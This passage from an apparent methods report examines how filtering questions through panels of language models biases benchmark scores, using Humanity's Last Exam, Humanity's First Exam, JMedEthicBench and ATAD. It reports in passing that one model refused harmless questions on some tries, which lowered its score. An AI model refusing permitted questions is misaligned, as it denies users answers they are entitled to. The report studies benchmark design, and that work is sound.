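| DeepSeek R1 | None (text-only questions) | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Released after the exam | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released after the exam | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | Released after the exam | 25.3% |

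The screening models score above zero because their answers vary between runs and because guesses on multiple-choice questions are sometimes correct. Retraining the AdversarialQA filter models with new random seeds had a similar effect.

DeepSeek R1 was not used to screen the questions, yet it scored only half a point more than o1, well within the margin of error. This suggests that the questions were also hard for models outside the screening panel. But this is only one comparison, and R1 answered only the questions without images. The three newer models don't provide further evidence, because their developers' earlier models were on the panel.

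Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They left in questions that models sometimes get right, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. GPT-5's 25.3% is a large enough change to count as evidence, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, several releases before OpenAI's models of late 2026.

The screening also affects a second finding, that models are badly overconfident on the exam. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence, it gets 20 wrong. If the test keeps only those 20 questions, the model appears to be 80% confident and never right. The calibration error was 83% to 89% for the four screening models in the table, 73% for R1 and 50% for GPT-5. R1's lower figure fits this explanation, though R1 may be better calibrated. Overconfidence on the exam is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence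 on ordinary questions, especially for the models that screened it.

### Wrong answers that survive the filter

As in other filtered tests, questions with wrong official answers tend to pass the screening. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts (3,500) had wrong official answers and all of them passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions left for the reviewers, who would have to catch them.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a check by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis, and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's official chemistry and biology answers. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse blamed the incentives, which rewarded contributors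 for writing questions the models got wrong, and released a smaller set of checked questions.

The organisers then ran their own check on a health-related subset and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the share rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. So part of the gap between the two checks comes from how many experts must dispute an answer before it counts as wrong. Neither rate should be applied to the whole exam, because biology, medicine and chemistry make up only about 18% of the questions, while mathematics makes up 41% and its answers are usually easier to settle.

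*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of the exam, distinguishes between defects in the question, the official answer and the worked solution. For example, a question may omit a condition that the solution needs, or an official answer may cover only part of what the question asks. Mistakes in the worked solution affect scores less, since the grader compares only final answers.

These errors also limit how high a model can legitimately score. If 18% of the answers in a subject are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly will score about 82%. A score well above that would be reason to suspect the model had memorised the answer key.

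### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of filter in *Humanity's First Exam* to find easy questions that models get wrong. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 original questions, each with three close variants, for a total of 544.

The first panel had one OpenAI model (GPT-5.5), two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite). Each model answered a candidate question four times, and Kelly and colleagues kept the question if any answer was wrong. For the variants, they added the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

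The best five of the 18 models tested later scored 96% to 98% on a single try. These scores are surprisingly high for a test built from model failures, and the lenient filter explains much of the result. If all five panel models answered a question correctly 97% of the time, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one of their 20 tries failed. Many questions could therefore enter the test even though the panel nearly always solved them. So could questions that only Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, got wrong.

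The tested models were also newer. All but two, including every top model, came out after collection ended. Kelly and colleagues removed flawed questions more aggressively than the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. They kept an original question only if at least three of four people solved it. An audit then discarded 115 of the remaining 251 groups for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong official answers or variants that changed the task. Without the audit, some of those flaws would have looked like model failures.

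Models do much worse when they have to be consistent. The last column below gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

| Developer | Models on the panel, first and later | Best model tested | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1, then 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Google | 2, then 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
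| Anthropic | 2, then 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

OpenAI had the fewest models on the panel and the best results, as one would expect from a same-family penalty. But Google and Anthropic had the same number of models on the panel and finished 12 points apart on the stricter measure, so the number of panel models can't explain the whole ranking. OpenAI's models may just be better at these tasks.

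A rule that keeps a question after any single failure is also unusually sensitive to one model's quirks. One model's answers determine whether a question stays only when every other model on the panel answers it correctly all four times. MMLU-Pro's rule dropped such questions because it removed anything most of the panel could solve.

In defence of the test, Kelly and colleagues point out that most of the models are newer than the questions and do about equally well on originals and variants. The similar scores don't address filter bias, because nearly the same panel filtered both sets. Their data on shared errors are more helpful. Among groups where at least three models failed, the most-missed question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the group. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one spatial question.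 Much of the remaining difficulty is evidently common to all three developers' models, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image.

### JMedEthicBench: families that filtered against families that did not

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly for a filter effect in *JMedEthicBench*, a benchmark of whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Language models wrote 3,350 harmful requests, and five other models filtered them: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. A request stayed in if at least two of the five refused it, which left 1,935. Language models then turned these into longer conversations that approach the harmful request gradually.

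Unlike the other filters in this report, this one keeps requests that the filter models handled safely, so any bias should raise rather than lower the scores of models from the same families.

Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five families used in the filter with three models from other families: Grok 4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the three outside models averaged 6.17. Claude models averaged 8.81 and GPT models 8.75, but Qwen (6.27), Gemini (5.66) and DeepSeek (5.62) were close to the outside models' average or below it. A rank test found no significant difference between the 15 filter-family models and the three outside models (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues concluded that Claude and GPT scored well because of their safety training, not because of the filter.

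That is plausible, but three models from outside the filter families are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the filter families' advantage runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, which suggests an advantage. The comparison also can't separate the filter's effect from differences in safety training. A DeepSeek model might have scored even lower on requests that DeepSeek had not helped to choose. The researchers could test this by rerunning the filter without one family's votes and rescoring that family. Li did this with random panels and found that, in a panel of eight, a model's own vote lowered its score by about four points.

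Claude Sonnet 4 was both a filter model and a tested model, and it scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.1 (9.06 against 9.36). Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against a filter effect. But Opus is the larger model and might have led by more on unfiltered requests.

They also checked whether models did better on conversations written by their own family. After adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty, they found no significant difference for Gemini or Qwen, but Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on Claude's conversations. This rules out an advantage for Claude but is still a family difference. The scoring scale may explain it. Claude models already score near the maximum of 10, so they have little room to improve on mild conversations, where other models can catch up. If Claude writes milder attacks, its models would appear to do worse on them even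 without any special weakness.

### ATAD: one model as writer, checker and filter

Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) automated the entire process in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*. In their benchmark, ATAD, a model has to find what is wrong with a short text, such as a sentence that contradicts the others. One model writes a problem, a second checks it and a third, the filter model, tries to solve it. If the filter model succeeds, the first model writes a harder version, up to a set limit. A problem enters the benchmark once the filter model fails to solve it.

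In the main experiment, the same model played all three roles. Yoa and colleagues built four sets of 700 problems, one each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and tested 12 models on all four sets. The table shows the four models used to build the sets and a smaller Llama model.

| Model tested | GPT-4o's set | Gemini's set | Claude's set | Llama's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
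| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 44.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% | 44.3% | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9% | 47.4% | 63.3% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.4% | 43.6% | 64.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 46.7% |

On its own set, each of the four builders scored within 1.3 points of the average of the other three, and none had the best score.

Yoa and colleagues summarise the family effect with a "Bias Index", the average score of models from the builder's family minus the average of all others. They report values between -0.57 and 2.00 and conclude that there is no family advantage. But applying their formula to their published scores gives about +14 for GPT, -5 for Gemini, -9 for Claude and +4 for Llama. Even these larger values are not good evidence of bias, because the index does not account for how strong the models are. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini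 1.5 Flash did badly on all four sets, which lowered their families' averages.

Comparing the same models across sets avoids that problem, and it makes the Llama results look less neutral. Llama 3.3 70B was about level with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the other three sets but 6.3 points behind on the Llama set. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, trailed Gemini by 16 to 28 points on the other sets but by 11 on the Llama set, where it also beat GPT-4o.

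Several effects could combine to produce this. The larger Llama, Llama 3.3, lost points as the filter model. It also wrote and checked the answers, so its smaller relative may have gained by tending to agree with it on which answers are correct. Noisy answers could also have reduced the gaps between strong and weak models. Because one model played all three roles, the experiment can't separate a penalty for filtering from an advantage for writing, and the two could cancel out.

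A smaller experiment used a different model family for each role, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the problems, GPT-4o checking them and Gemini 2.0 Flash serving as the filter model. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points below its average on the original four sets, the largest drop among the seven models reported, and fell from first place to third. The other six changed by between -2.5 and +1.6 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, from the same family as the filter model, lost only 0.9.

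Yoa and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking is broadly stable. The result is also consistent with filtering that lowers the score of the exact model used as the filter but has little or no effect on other models in its family. However, testing one related model on one new set is a weak test, and it could easily miss a family effect of a point or two.

### Replacing a commercial model is not retraining it

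When Nie and colleagues retrained RoBERTa between rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, they kept its pretrained base and chose which examples to add. They could also train another RoBERTa without those examples as a control. A benchmark builder who replaces GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 can do none of this, because OpenAI decides what changes. The new model may differ in its pretrained base, its training data and its rules about what to refuse.

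A second collection might then fool the model less often because the model is more capable, or because its developer happened to train it on similar questions, or even on the first collection. If the developer did train on the first collection, it has in effect retrained the filter model on the previous round, without telling the builders which questions it used or how often. Phan and colleagues list models released after their exam separately because the developers had access to the public questions.

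Changes to a model that have little to do with its ability can also alter which questions a filter keeps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions on 1.6% of its tries at Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its score on the 16-try measure by 4.4 points. A filter that counts refusals as failures would keep questions that triggered a developer's safety system, and the next version of that system might allow those questions.

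Builders also don't control when a commercial model is replaced. Kelly and colleagues added two models to their panel partway through because new models had come out. By the time they ran the final tests, Google had withdrawn one of the two, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Nobody can now score Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions it was used to select, so the penalty specific to that model can't be separated from the penalty shared by its family. Saved answers would record its votes, but builders need to hold a model's weights to test it on new questions after it is withdrawn, or to retrain it in a controlled round.
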